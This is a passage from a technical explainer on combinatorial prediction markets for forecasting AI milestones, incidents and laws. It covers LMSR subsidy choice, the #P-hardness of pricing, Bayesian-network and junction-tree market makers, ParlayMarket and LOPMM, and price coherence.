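This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) explains that it is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions match. So anyone who disagrees with the prices expects to gain by trading, and their expected profit is b times the divergence. If the closing prices are right, the sponsor's expected loss is also b times a divergence, that of the closing prices from the opening ones.

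The trader who bought 40 securities on "M and I", and believes the new price of 0.272 is correct, expects to make about 1.5 units. The conditional bettor expects to make 4.1. Someone who learned privately whether the milestone had arrived could expect to make 6.3 units by trading on the incident. This is 100 times the fall in entropy from learning M, measured with natural logarithms, so it is the previous section's value of information in another unit. For this reason, the LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as a price. It recommends setting b according to the question's importance, and perhaps lowering it once key facts become public, because the sponsor no longer has to pay for them.

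### Choosing b

*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) shows that the number of securities needed to move a price equals b times the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The 40 securities in the example changed the log-odds of "M and I" by 0.4. If b is too small, one careless trader can move a price a long way, but if it is too large, well-informed traders with limited money barely move the price and the sponsor risks a large loss. According to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025), this trade-off makes it hard to use one value of b across many varied markets.

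A sponsor can choose b to fit a budget. In *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012) usually start all states at equal probability and set b to the budget divided by the logarithm of the number of states. With a budget of 1,000 units, b is 481 for three events and 72 for twenty. Buying 40 securities would move a price of 0.20 to 0.214 in the first market and to 0.303 in the second. Adding events on a fixed budget therefore makes every price easier to move, including the prices of the original questions.

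A market that attracts enough traders no longer needs the subsidy, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Polymarket, for example, began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book.

### Small probabilities

The LMSR pays little for correcting small probabilities. The table assumes that the trader's new number is right and that b is still 100.

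| Correction | Expected profit | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 0.7 | 230 |

The trades in the last two rows change a risk estimate tenfold, which could matter a lot to a regulator, but they pay less than a modest change near the middle of the scale. Lowering an exaggerated estimate is especially unattractive because the trader must deposit 230 units to make an expected 0.7, while the same deposit would earn about 9 units in a year at 4% interest. An inflated estimate of a catastrophe's probability could therefore stay in the market even if every trader thought it was too high.

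Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, trace this to how the LMSR distributes its subsidy. At a price p, the expected amount left for future traders is b times the entropy of p. With b = 100, that is 69 units at 50%, 5.6 at 1% and 0.8 at 0.1%. They note that earlier research focused on limiting the total loss and paid little attention to which prices the subsidy supports. A different formula can provide more subsidy at extreme prices, but only by providing less at others. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, proved that, for a fixed maximum loss, no market maker can be more liquid than another at every price.

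Conditional bets have a similar problem when the condition is unlikely. The expected profit is b times the probability of the condition times the divergence between the old and new conditional forecasts. In the running example, the milestone has a 50% chance and the bettor's expected profit is 4.1 units. If the milestone had a 2% chance, the same correction would have an expected profit of 0.16 units.

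The sponsor can compensate with a larger b, but this is expensive. To make the correction from 1% to 0.1% worth 10 units, b would have to be about 1,480. If the market opened at 1%, the sponsor could then lose more than 6,800 units on that one question.

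## Why does exact pricing become infeasible with many events?

Forty yes/no AI events have about 1.1 trillion possible states. At eight bytes each, their probabilities would fill nearly nine terabytes, and a computer that adds a billion numbers a second would need 18 minutes to go through them once. For sixty events it would need more than 36 years.

The market maker doesn't have to store the table, though. Under the LMSR, the opening prices and the list of past trades determine every current price, and that list may be short. Computing a price from this information is the hard part.

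### Pricing as counting

Suppose a market on the milestone (M), the incident (I) and the law (L) opens with all eight states equally likely, and b is 100. Each state starts with a weight of 1. When someone buys 40 securities on "M and I", the market maker multiplies the weights of the two states where those securities pay by exp(40/100), or 1.49. The price of a security on any combination is the sum of the weights of the states where it pays, divided by the sum of all eight weights. The price for an incident is now 4.98/8.98, or 0.555.

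Before anyone trades, all the weights are 1, so a contract's price is the fraction of states in which it pays. For example, a contract that pays if "M or I" and "I or L" are both true opens at 5/8, because five of the eight states meet both conditions. *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments* (Chen, Goel and Pennock, 2008) uses this fact to show that pricing such contracts is at least as hard as counting the states that meet their conditions, since multiplying the opening price by the total number of states gives that count.

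A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is easy to check, even if it may be hard to find. One example is whether 100 events can turn out in a way that meets 300 stated conditions, because a computer can quickly check any complete list of outcomes. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many lists of outcomes meet all 300 conditions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, rather than doubling with each added event. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

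Counting the states that meet a set of conditions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If every condition has the form "A or B", the state where all the events happen meets all of them, but counting every state that does is still #P-hard.

### Allowing only bets on two events

A sponsor can't avoid the problem by banning long contracts. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen and colleagues proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard even if every bet has the form "A or B", because a series of large trades can reproduce the count.

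In the three-event market, a trader buys 208 securities on "M or I" and 208 on "I or L". With b at 100, each purchase multiplies the weights of the states where those securities pay out by 8, the total number of states.

| States | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Five that meet both conditions | 64 | 320 |
| Two that meet one condition | 8 | 16 |
| One that meets neither | 1 | 1 |

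The total weight is 337. Dividing by 64 and rounding down gives 5, the number of states that meet both conditions. The other states don't change this count because if at least one state meets both conditions, at most seven don't, and seven weights of 8 add up to less than 64. The trader can calculate the total weight from the bill, which is 100 × ln(337/8), or 374 units.

The same trick works for any number of events and conditions, so a program that could quickly price every possible series of two-event trades could also solve a #P-hard counting problem. Contracts on "A and B" are no easier to price, since buying one is equivalent to selling "not A or not B".

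### The order in which milestones arrive

Forecasters may also want to bet on the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Fifteen capabilities can arrive in about 1.3 trillion orders, slightly more than the number of states for forty yes/no events. A simple bet might be that a capability arrives in a certain position, such as third, or that it arrives before another. Chen and colleagues proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard for both kinds of bet.

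An exchange that only matches traders with each other must instead find a set of orders for which the money it collects covers the payouts however events turn out. Suppose three people each offer 0.70 for a security that pays 1 if its statement is true. The statements are "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A". The exchange can't accept just two of these orders, because it would collect 1.40 and might owe 2. But it can accept all three, because at most two of the statements can be true, so it would collect 2.10 and never owe more than 2.

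*Betting on Permutations* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) studies this task for rankings, and *Combinatorial Betting* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) summarizes the results for yes/no events. The table assumes that the exchange can fill part of an order.

| Bets allowed | Matching traders | LMSR pricing |
|---|---|---|
| A milestone arrives in a given position | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
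| One milestone arrives before another | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Logical combinations of many yes/no events | co-NP-complete | #P-hard, even for pairs |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and co-NP-complete problems are also thought to have no fast solution.

The contrast is clearest in the first row, where traders bet on positions in a ranking. An exchange can check that a set of orders is safe by finding the one ranking that would cost it the most. This is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs at the highest total value, which well-known algorithms solve quickly. The LMSR market maker has to add up the weights of all the rankings, and that sum is the permanent of a matrix, which is #P-hard to compute.

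Easy matching doesn't guarantee any trades, however, because a set of orders that fit together may not exist.

For ten milestones, the market maker can list all 3.6 million possible orders. For larger numbers of milestones, Chen and colleagues propose an approximation for bets on positions that stores only a table of the probability that each milestone arrives in each position. With fifteen milestones, the table has 225 entries. After each trade, the market maker rescales the table until each row and column adds up to 1 again. At b = 100, the approximation's maximum loss approaches 4,062 units if the market maker splits trades into very small steps, compared with 2,790 for an exact LMSR. A real market would also need a rule for milestones that haven't arrived by the deadline.

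### Contracts that stay cheap to price

**Date ranges.** A forecaster might bet that the milestone will arrive between March and September 2028. Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, price such bets with a binary tree. The top node covers the whole period, the two below it split that period, and so on down. Each node stores a combined weight for its dates, so the market maker can price a range by combining a few nodes, and a trade changes only a few. The work grows with the logarithm of the number of different dates that traders have used in their bets. For ten years of daily dates, the tree needs about 12 levels.

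An ordinary table could also handle 3,652 days. Carnegie Mellon University ran an LMSR market with 365 possible opening dates for a new computer science building. The tree is more useful for quantities with millions of possible values, such as the computing power used to train a model or an AI company's revenue.

Finer dates also raise the sponsor's maximum loss. With b = 100 and equal opening probabilities, the maximum is 820 units for days and 1,138 for hours. Dudík and colleagues' second design runs linked markets at several levels of detail, with a smaller b at finer levels, so the total loss stays below a fixed limit however precise the dates become. A sponsor who cares more about the year than the week can spend more of the subsidy on forecasting the year.

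*Combinatorial Prediction Markets for Event Hierarchies* (Guo and Pennock, 2009) considers bets on totals arranged in a tree. Suppose a market covers ten categories of AI incident, each with between 0 and 100 incidents in a year, and people can bet on each category and on the overall total. There are about 10²⁰ possible sets of counts. Instead of summing over all of them, the market maker can work out the distribution for each category, combine the first two into a distribution for their sum, add the third, and so on. This takes about 455,000 multiplications. The market maker then adjusts the result for bets on the total itself.

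The method works if the sponsor fixes the tree and the weights in advance. Guo and Pennock proved that pricing becomes NP-hard if traders can choose their own weights or bet on the sum of any set of categories. A sponsor could therefore divide incidents by type, or by country and then type, but couldn't allow bets on every mixture of the two.

The same approach works for the latest of several dates. Guo and Pennock's example is a video game that is finished only when its graphics, sound and network code are all finished. An AI milestone that requires several separate capabilities has the same structure.

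**Elimination tournaments.** A knockout tournament with 64 teams has 63 games and about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ possible results. Chen, Goel and Pennock give a polynomial-time method for pricing bets on who wins any game and on who would win if two given teams met. A bet on the winner of one game changes the stored probabilities for only that game and the later games it leads to, at most six in total. The method would suit a knockout contest between AI systems, but few other AI questions have this form.

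### A geometric test

*Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (Hossain, Wang and Yu, 2024) gives a general test for cases like these. It shows that LMSR pricing is equivalent to a problem in computational geometry, in which a program has to add up the weights of the points in a region and sometimes multiply them all by the same number. How quickly the program can do this depends on how freely the available contracts can pick out states.

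For any two dates, some date range includes both, another includes only the first, another only the second, and another neither. This fails with three dates, because no range includes the first and third but leaves out the second. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of contracts is the largest number of states that the contracts can separate in every possible way, so it is 2 for date ranges.

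Hossain and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension stays bounded as the market grows, the market maker can price contracts in time that grows more slowly than the number of states. If the dimension grows without limit, no method that uses memory proportional to the number of states can guarantee this. The dimension grows without limit for bets on yes/no events and for bets on which of two milestones comes first.

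Even an algorithm that takes less than linear time can be very slow when people bet on several dates at once, such as "the milestone arrives in 2028 and the first serious incident occurs in 2029". The table shows how the computation grows for ten years of daily dates, ignoring constant factors.

| Dates forecast together | States | Steps per price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,652 | 12 |
| 2 | 13 million | 3,700 |
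| 3 | 49 billion | 13 million |

Each further date multiplies the work by 3,652, so even with the test, the work grows exponentially with the number of questions. A much faster LMSR method for two dates is unlikely, because it would also provide a way to multiply matrices faster than any method known in 2024. The quadratic rule allows much faster pricing for two dates, in time roughly proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of states, but it lacks the LMSR's modularity.

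The negative result for yes/no events depends partly on the market's opening prices. It applies even if people can bet only on single events, because the theorem allows any opening prices, including unrelated ones for each of the 1.1 trillion possible combinations of outcomes for forty events. If all combinations start out equally likely, the events are independent, and bets on each event can run in a separate market. But if a sponsor opens the market with a detailed joint forecast, the prices of even these simple bets can be hard to compute.

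### What hardness means for forty real questions

The #P-hardness results mean that no single method can quickly price every possible set of trades, unless every problem in #P can be solved quickly. They don't show that any particular market is hard to price. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2012) notes that many practical algorithms can calculate these prices despite the worst-case result.

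The trades in the proof are also unusual. With forty events and b = 100, each purchase would be about 2,773 securities, enough to move a price from 50% to almost exactly 100%, and the trader would have to make such purchases on many overlapping pairs of events. Smaller trades alone don't make exact pricing easy, but it can be easy if the events are linked in certain patterns.

Guo and Pennock point out that if events start out independent, groups of them stay independent as long as no trade links one group to another. Forty questions in eight unlinked groups of five need only 8 × 32 = 256 numbers. A single bet that combines events from two groups merges them into a group of ten, which raises the total to 1,216.

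AI questions probably won't stay in separate groups, because a major capability milestone could affect almost everything else. But if traders only bet on how the milestone is related to each of the other 39 events, and never link those events directly, the market maker can consider the cases with and without the milestone separately. The other events are independent within each case, so the market maker needs 78 two-term sums instead of 1.1 trillion terms. If traders also link most of the 39 events to one another, this shortcut no longer works, and the market maker has to use a simplified model of the dependencies or approximate the prices.

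## How can a model of the dependencies keep the calculation manageable?

A market maker can store how the events depend on each other instead of the full table of states. The sponsor can draw a network of dependencies before trading starts, or the market maker can learn the dependencies from the trades.

### A network with five numbers

A Bayesian network has an arrow from each event to every event that directly depends on it, and a small table of probabilities for each event. In the running example, one arrow goes from the milestone to the incident and another from the incident to the law.

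| Event | Depends directly on | Stored probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone (M) | nothing | 0.5 |
| Incident (I) | M | 0.4 if M occurs, 0.1 if not |
| Law (L) | I | 0.6 if I occurs, 0.2 if not |

The market maker can calculate the probability of any of the eight states by multiplying one number from each row. There is no arrow from M to L because the law depends on the milestone only through the incident.

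A chain of forty yes/no events needs 79 numbers instead of 1.1 trillion. If each of the forty depends directly on up to three others, 320 numbers are enough. Laskey and colleagues describe a SciCast example with 18 related questions on subjects such as Arctic sea ice and sardine stocks. Most had more than two possible answers, so a full table would have needed over 200 billion probabilities, while the network needed about 1,500.

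### How one trade spreads

The market maker still has to calculate prices from the stored numbers. The standard method groups the events into overlapping clusters, keeps a full table for each cluster, and connects the clusters in a tree, called a junction tree. The running example needs two clusters, one for M and I and one for I and L.

Suppose the incident specialist again raises P(I given M) from 0.4 to 0.6.

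| Cluster | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and I | milestone, incident | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| | milestone, no incident | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| | no milestone, incident | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | no milestone, no incident | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| I and L | incident, law | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| | incident, no law | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| | no incident, law | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| | no incident, no law | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The market maker first updates the cluster for M and I, which raises P(I) from 0.25 to 0.35. In the other cluster, it then multiplies the rows with an incident by 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 and the rows without one by 0.65/0.75 = 0.867. P(L) becomes 0.34, the same as in the full eight-state calculation.

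In a larger tree, the market maker repeats this step from each cluster to the next until it has updated them all. Updates also travel against the arrows, so a bet that raised the law's probability from 0.30 to 0.50 would raise the incident's to 0.32 and the milestone's to 0.53.

### Treewidth

A cluster of k yes/no events has 2ᵏ rows, so the size of the largest cluster mostly determines how much computation is needed. Clusters grow when the network has loops. Suppose the milestone also affects investment in AI, and the law depends on both investment and the incident. News about the milestone can now change the law's probability in two ways, through the incident and through investment. To handle both correctly, the market maker needs one cluster for the milestone, incident and investment, and another for the incident, investment and law, each with eight rows.

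Treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, when the clusters are chosen to make that size as small as possible. Subtracting one gives a simple chain a treewidth of 1, although Laskey and colleagues don't subtract it. The table shows the most rows that 100 yes/no events could need.

| Treewidth | Rows in all clusters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 396 |
| 10 | about 184,000 |
| 20 | about 168 million |
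| 30 | about 150 billion |

*Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) recommends checking the treewidth before ruling out exact calculation, because treewidth is the limiting factor rather than the number of events.

Adding one influence on every AI event, such as a milestone or the level of investment, raises the treewidth by only one. Direct links among the remaining events are harder to handle. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites a proof that once a random network has enough links per event, its treewidth almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of events. A sponsor can't avoid this difficulty by choosing a special structure for a high-treewidth network either. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that, under standard assumptions, no family of yes/no networks with unlimited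 treewidth allows exact calculation in time polynomial in the treewidth.

In *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledged that people's best answers to real questions don't fit a low-treewidth network. A sponsor who uses one has to leave out some real dependencies, so the prices can be coherent but wrong.

### What each trader can afford to lose

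The market maker also has to make sure that every trader can pay their losses whatever happens. A trader with bets on forty events could have a different final balance in each of 1.1 trillion states, and the market maker has to find the lowest.

A simple solution is to reserve enough money for the largest possible loss on each bet separately. This is safe, but it ties up money unnecessarily. In an example from Laskey and colleagues, a trader pays $7 for a contract that pays $10 if A occurs and $3 for one that pays $10 if A doesn't occur. The trader is certain to get $10 back but can't use it for other bets until the question resolves, which could take years for a question about AI in 2035.

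Suppose a trader makes three bets in the running example, with b = 100.

| Bet | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise P(I given M) from 0.4 to 0.6 | 40.5 if milestone and incident | 40.5 if milestone, no incident |
| Lower P(I given no M) from 0.1 to 0.05 | 5.4 if no milestone, no incident | 69.3 if no milestone, incident |
| Raise P(L given I) from 0.6 to 0.8 | 28.8 if incident and law | 69.3 if incident, no law |

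The three possible losses add up to 179 units, but the trader can't lose all three bets, because the first counts only if the milestone arrives and the second only if it doesn't. The trader loses the most, 138.6 units, if there is an incident but no milestone and no law.

Sun and colleagues find this worst case without listing all the states, by passing minimums through the junction tree. In the I and L cluster, the trader's worst result is a loss of 69.3 if there is an incident and zero if there isn't. The market maker adds these results to the matching rows of the M and I cluster, and the lowest of the four totals is −138.6. The method works because an LMSR profit is b times the logarithm of a probability ratio. A trade multiplies the probabilities in one cluster, so it adds a gain or loss to the trader's profit for each outcome in that cluster.

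The same method shows how far a trader can move a price. Let p be the current probability of an event, c₁ the trader's lowest balance if the event occurs, and c₀ their lowest balance if it doesn't. The new probability x must satisfy

p × exp(−c₁/b) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p) × exp(−c₀/b).

With 100 units and no earlier bets, a trader could move the probability of the incident from 0.25 to anywhere between 0.09 and 0.72. Earlier bets can widen or narrow this range. The market maker can also use current prices to calculate a trader's average balance if the event occurs and if it doesn't, so that the trader can see whether they are already betting on it.

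Sun and colleagues originally kept a copy of the whole tree for each trader. This wastes memory because most traders bet on only a few events. It also means updating every copy whenever the network changes. *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Laskey and colleagues, 2014) instead builds a small tree from each trader's own trades. Laskey and colleagues compared the two methods in simulated tournaments with 16 to 64 teams. On average, the full copies took about eight times as much computing time and six times as much memory as the small trees.

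SciCast used a simpler method, which checks every combination of the events that a trader's bets have in common. It works well if few bets overlap, but a chain of twenty linked bets would need a table with more than a million entries. When the table got too large, SciCast ignored some of the offsets between bets. Traders still couldn't go broke, but the market might refuse a bet they could afford. Laskey and colleagues report that SciCast rarely needed to ignore offsets.

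### Speed and scale

Sun and colleagues tested random networks of 30 to 960 yes/no events and found that the time to update the probabilities after a trade hardly depended on the number of events. Their program easily handled a treewidth of 10 but slowed noticeably at 20. Hanson reported that an ordinary laptop could handle 1,000 events with a treewidth of 10 in a fraction of a second.

Traders also have to wait while the market maker updates its prices. Sun and colleagues simulated 100 people trading on a standard 37-event network with a treewidth of 4. Each update took 0.3 seconds, and the market rejected any trade that arrived in the meantime. It rejected 1.2% of trades when they arrived at an average of two a minute, 4% at eight a minute, and 14.3% at thirty. A queue would avoid many of these rejections.

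These speeds would be enough for a specialist AI market. Laskey and colleagues report that SciCast received about 200 forecasts a day, and that their software supported 600 live questions and more than 10,000 in simulations. A large exchange is much busier. Moshrefi and colleagues counted 11.4 million trades in combination contracts on Kalshi during one week in September 2026, or about 1,100 a minute. A market maker that takes 0.3 seconds per update could process only 200 updates a minute.

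### Betting on a missing link

The clusters also limit which bets the market can accept directly. Pennock and Xia proved that if the events in a bet are all directly linked to one another, the network keeps its structure and the market maker can update it in polynomial time. This result applies to networks in which any two events that directly affect a third are also linked to each other.

That condition matters even for bets on single events. Suppose a law's chance of passing depends on whether an incident occurs and who wins an election, and these two are independent. If someone bets that the law will pass, all the states in which it passes become more likely. The incident and the election result are then correlated, because both help explain why the law would pass. A network that treats them as independent can no longer represent the prices, so the market maker must put both in the same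 cluster from the start.

A trader may also want to bet on a link that the sponsor left out. In the running example, that trader may think governments would respond to the milestone without waiting for an incident, and want to raise P(L given M) from 0.36 to 0.50. M and L aren't in the same cluster. The market maker could refuse the bet, keep the chain and find the nearest prices that fit the chain, or add a link from M to L.

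| | P(L given M) | P(L given no M) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| With a new link | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Nearest prices without the link | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The last row uses Sun and colleagues' method for such cases, which minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prices the trader requested. The trader gets only part of the requested change. The market's probability of a law without the milestone also rises, though the trader had no opinion about it. Laskey and colleagues rejected this approach because it could commit people to bets they didn't want.

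SciCast added the link instead, and required a larger minimum bet as the treewidth increased. A sponsor could do the same for AI questions, but a forecaster with little money might then be unable to bet on an unexpected link, even with good evidence for it. A reader of Hanson's post worried that if people can add correlations until the model reaches its treewidth limit, the resulting model may be very strange, especially for subjects such as US elections where almost everything is correlated.

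Removing a link is also difficult. The market maker can delete the link between M and L only if the prices make them exactly independent once the incident is known, and no trader profits from arranging that. The market maker could make the necessary trades itself and accept the loss, but some traders' holdings would then no longer fit the smaller network. Those traders would still receive the correct payouts but couldn't use the holdings to support new bets. SciCast never had to remove a link, partly because questions leave the network when they resolve, but long-running AI questions would stay in it for years.

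### Learning the links from trades

Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, propose a market maker that learns the dependencies as people trade. It uses a Markov network, in which links have strengths but no direction. Each event has one parameter, θᵢ, and each pair of events has another, Wᵢⱼ. If xᵢ is 1 when event i occurs and 0 otherwise, the probability of a state is proportional to

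exp(Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where the second sum covers every pair of events. Physicists know this as the Ising model. Forty events need 40 + 780 = 820 parameters.

This model can represent the running example exactly. The milestone multiplies the odds of an incident by six, from 1/9 to 2/3, so the parameter for that pair is ln 6, or 1.79. An incident also multiplies the odds of a law by six, from 1/4 to 3/2, so the parameter for that pair is also ln 6. The parameter for the milestone and the law is zero.

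The parameter for each pair starts at zero, and the market maker adjusts the parameters after each trade. It treats the trader's target price as evidence of the true probability and calculates how each parameter affects the gap between that price and its own. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that narrows the gap. This is stochastic gradient descent, the same basic method developers use to train neural networks.

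Suppose the model already matches the running example, and a trader who thinks the probability of "M and I" is 0.30 buys it at 0.20. With the step size of 0.2 that Rana and colleagues use in their simulations, the model's estimate rises only to about 0.21. The model would fully adopt the new price only after more trades confirmed it. Its other estimates also change slightly, including P(L given I), which rises from 0.60 to 0.607. An LMSR bet on the milestone and the incident would not change P(L given I), so the model doesn't fully preserve modularity.

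The market maker then updates its other prices with internal bookkeeping entries, which Rana and colleagues call shadow trades. A combination can therefore have an up-to-date price even if nobody has traded it for weeks.

To calculate prices from the parameters, the market maker uses belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each event's probabilities using those of its neighbors. This gives exact results if the network has no loops. With loops, the market maker can run the same steps until the probabilities stop changing, but the results are approximate. A network that links every pair of forty events has a treewidth of 39, so ParlayMarket greatly reduces the number of parameters but not the computation needed for exact pricing. Rana and colleagues describe its prices as globally consistent, which is true if the calculation is exact, but approximate prices for a large market can contradict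 each other.

### What ParlayMarket guarantees

In ParlayMarket, Rana and colleagues emphasize that their market maker's expected loss grows no faster than the square of the number of events, whereas running a separate LMSR market for every combination makes the loss grow exponentially. Moshrefi and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on ParlayMarket, point out in a later paper that an exact joint LMSR also avoids this exponential loss. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether the computation saved by ParlayMarket's approximation justifies its weaker guarantee.

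The bound on ParlayMarket's expected loss has two parts. Ignoring constant factors, it is

bρ²n²/η + T × bη,

where ρ measures how strongly the events are correlated, η is the step size and T is the number of trades. The first part is the cost of learning the dependencies. The second grows with every trade, because the parameters keep moving slightly even after the model has learned them. A smaller step size reduces this part but makes learning more expensive. The joint LMSR's maximum loss doesn't depend on the number of trades.

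The LMSR limit holds for any sequence of trades, even if the traders are malicious. The proof for ParlayMarket, by contrast, assumes that informed traders arrive at random and reveal the correct probabilities, that correlations are weak, and that the model's average error stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of events. Rana and colleagues argue that the shadow trades make the last assumption plausible, but they don't prove it for every market.

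They also argue that any market maker's worst-case loss must grow at least quadratically with n, because there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of events and the sponsor can lose money on each. But they add up these losses as if the pairs were separate. An exact joint LMSR uses trades on one pair to update its prices for the others, and its total loss can't exceed b × n × ln 2. For large n, that is far below any fixed multiple of bn².

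### Effects that no pair reveals

Suppose two rival companies each have a 50% chance of reaching a capability milestone, independently of each other. A third event, sabotage of a data center, has a 40% chance if exactly one company reaches the milestone, because the other then has a motive, and a 10% chance otherwise.

Sabotage then has a probability of 0.25 overall, 0.25 if the first company reaches the milestone, and 0.25 if the second does, so every pair of events is independent. A model fitted to the pairs would give sabotage a probability of 0.25 in all four situations. The true probability that both companies succeed and sabotage occurs is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, but the model's estimate is 0.0625.

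The model has no parameter for a three-way effect, so letting traders bet on all three events together doesn't solve this problem. The model can lower its price for the combination only by distorting its prices for single events or pairs. Later trades correcting those distortions would push the combination's price back up. With b = 100, an informed trader could expect to make about 1.5 units each time they moved that price from 0.0625 to 0.025, so the sponsor could pay repeatedly for the same information. Rana and colleagues' proof that larger combinations speed up learning doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that some setting of the pairwise parameters fits every traded combination.

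Logical relationships are another problem, because the exponential formula gives every state a positive probability, including impossible ones such as "the milestone arrives by 2027 but not by 2028". Rana and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to build such constraints into the list of events first. They also have a version for questions with several mutually exclusive answers, which would let a sponsor ask for the year of the milestone in a single question.

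### Nine simulated events, and no bets on combinations

Rana and colleagues simulated markets with four to nine events. Each event occurred if its random score ended above a threshold, and every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.3. In each round, an informed trader bet on one contract, chosen at random from the single events and all their combinations. ParlayMarket's average loss per contract halved with each added event, so its total loss across all contracts stayed at about 0.15 per round. Losses for separate LMSR markets grew rapidly.

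The comparison doesn't include an exact joint LMSR, although a computer could easily run one for nine events, which have only 512 joint states. The simulated world also suits the model, because all its dependence comes from correlations between pairs of scores. A world that included the sabotage example would be a harder test.

The results reversed when informed traders bet only on single events. ParlayMarket then had the highest losses, peaking at about 0.18 per contract per round, while separate markets and two models that started with information about the correlations lost between 0.02 and 0.06. ParlayMarket mispriced the combinations because single-event prices gave it too little evidence to estimate the correlations.

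This is a serious problem for AI forecasting, where most markets still cover one outcome at a time. A sponsor who launched ParlayMarket with a list of AI questions and waited for combination trades might get poor estimates of the dependencies the market was meant to find. Paying specialists to suggest the first links between questions would help. A fixed Bayesian network uses specialists' knowledge from the start, and its sponsor can inspect each assumption.

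### A replay of one night of basketball

Rana and colleagues also tested ParlayMarket on Kalshi's markets for six basketball games on March 7, 2026. The data covered 732 single-event markets and 5,918 listed combinations of two to ten events. They trained a separate model for each game, each covering 73 to 135 events, and used approximate belief propagation. The program then processed 3,710 price updates and 5,436 combination trades in order.

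The researchers tested two uses of the model. In one, ParlayMarket only offered prices for combinations, and the simulated trader accepted any price no higher than the one actually paid. In the other, ParlayMarket also ran the single-event markets. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by how much returns vary, so a higher ratio means more profit for the risk.

| Method | Trades | Profit | Sharpe ratio |
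|---|---|---|---|
| Actual Kalshi prices | 5,436 | $244,191 | 0.72 |
| ParlayMarket for combinations only | 3,973 | $113,985 | 1.00 |
| ParlayMarket for all markets | 5,436 | $158,578 | 0.71 |

The replay shows that the software can handle more than a hundred related events per game and offer prices that many bettors would have accepted. The evidence that it prices combinations better is weak. Both versions earned less than the actual prices did, and the higher Sharpe ratio comes from just five hourly returns. Profit also doesn't measure forecasting accuracy, because a market maker can make money when bettors overpay. Kalshi's combination prices include a markup, which Rana and colleagues tried to remove before training. Each game had its own model, so the test didn't examine links between games. A market on AI capabilities, incidents and laws would need similar links.

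### Storing only the combinations people trade

Moshrefi and colleagues' newer design, LOPMM, can include three-way effects. It gives each combination of events its own parameters, which capture only what the parameters for the smaller combinations inside it don't. In the sabotage example, the parameters for single events and pairs would show no dependence, and those for all three events together would capture the whole effect.

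The computation needed to price a contract depends on how many events the contract combines, not on how many the market covers. For m events, it grows in proportion to 4ᵐ, which is 64 for three events and about 1.1 trillion for twenty. This approach would suit AI questions, since forecasters rarely need to combine more than a few at once. It is harder to use on Kalshi, where nearly 5% of the combination trades in the September data involved more than twenty events.

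The drawback is that prices for different combinations can be inconsistent. If a trader in the running example raises the milestone's price from 0.50 to 0.80, LOPMM's joint prices for the milestone and the incident imply a 34% chance of an incident, but the incident's own market stays at 25%.

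## Can a market run on loosely consistent prices and repair them?

A sponsor can also run a small separate market for each contract, let the prices contradict each other for a while, and have a program correct them between trades. Each trade is quick to price because the calculation uses only the contract someone is buying, while the corrections can take longer.

Suppose a sponsor runs two separate LMSR markets, each with b = 100. One prices a serious AI incident (I) at 0.25, and the other prices "M and I", the capability milestone together with an incident, at 0.30. These prices can't both be right, because "M and I" can't happen without an incident.

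### Which prices are coherent

The running example has eight states, but these two contracts can pay out in only three ways.

| What happens | I pays | "M and I" pays |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0 | 0 |
| Incident, no milestone | 1 | 0 |
| Milestone and incident | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a payoff vector. Two prices are coherent if they are a weighted average of the rows, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, because the weights can then serve as probabilities. The running example's prices, 0.25 and 0.20, come from weights of 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20. Prices of 0.25 and 0.30 are incoherent because they would require a weight of −0.05 on the middle row.

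The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the payoff vectors. Here it is a triangle with the three rows as its corners. The hull never has more dimensions than the market has contracts, however many states there are.

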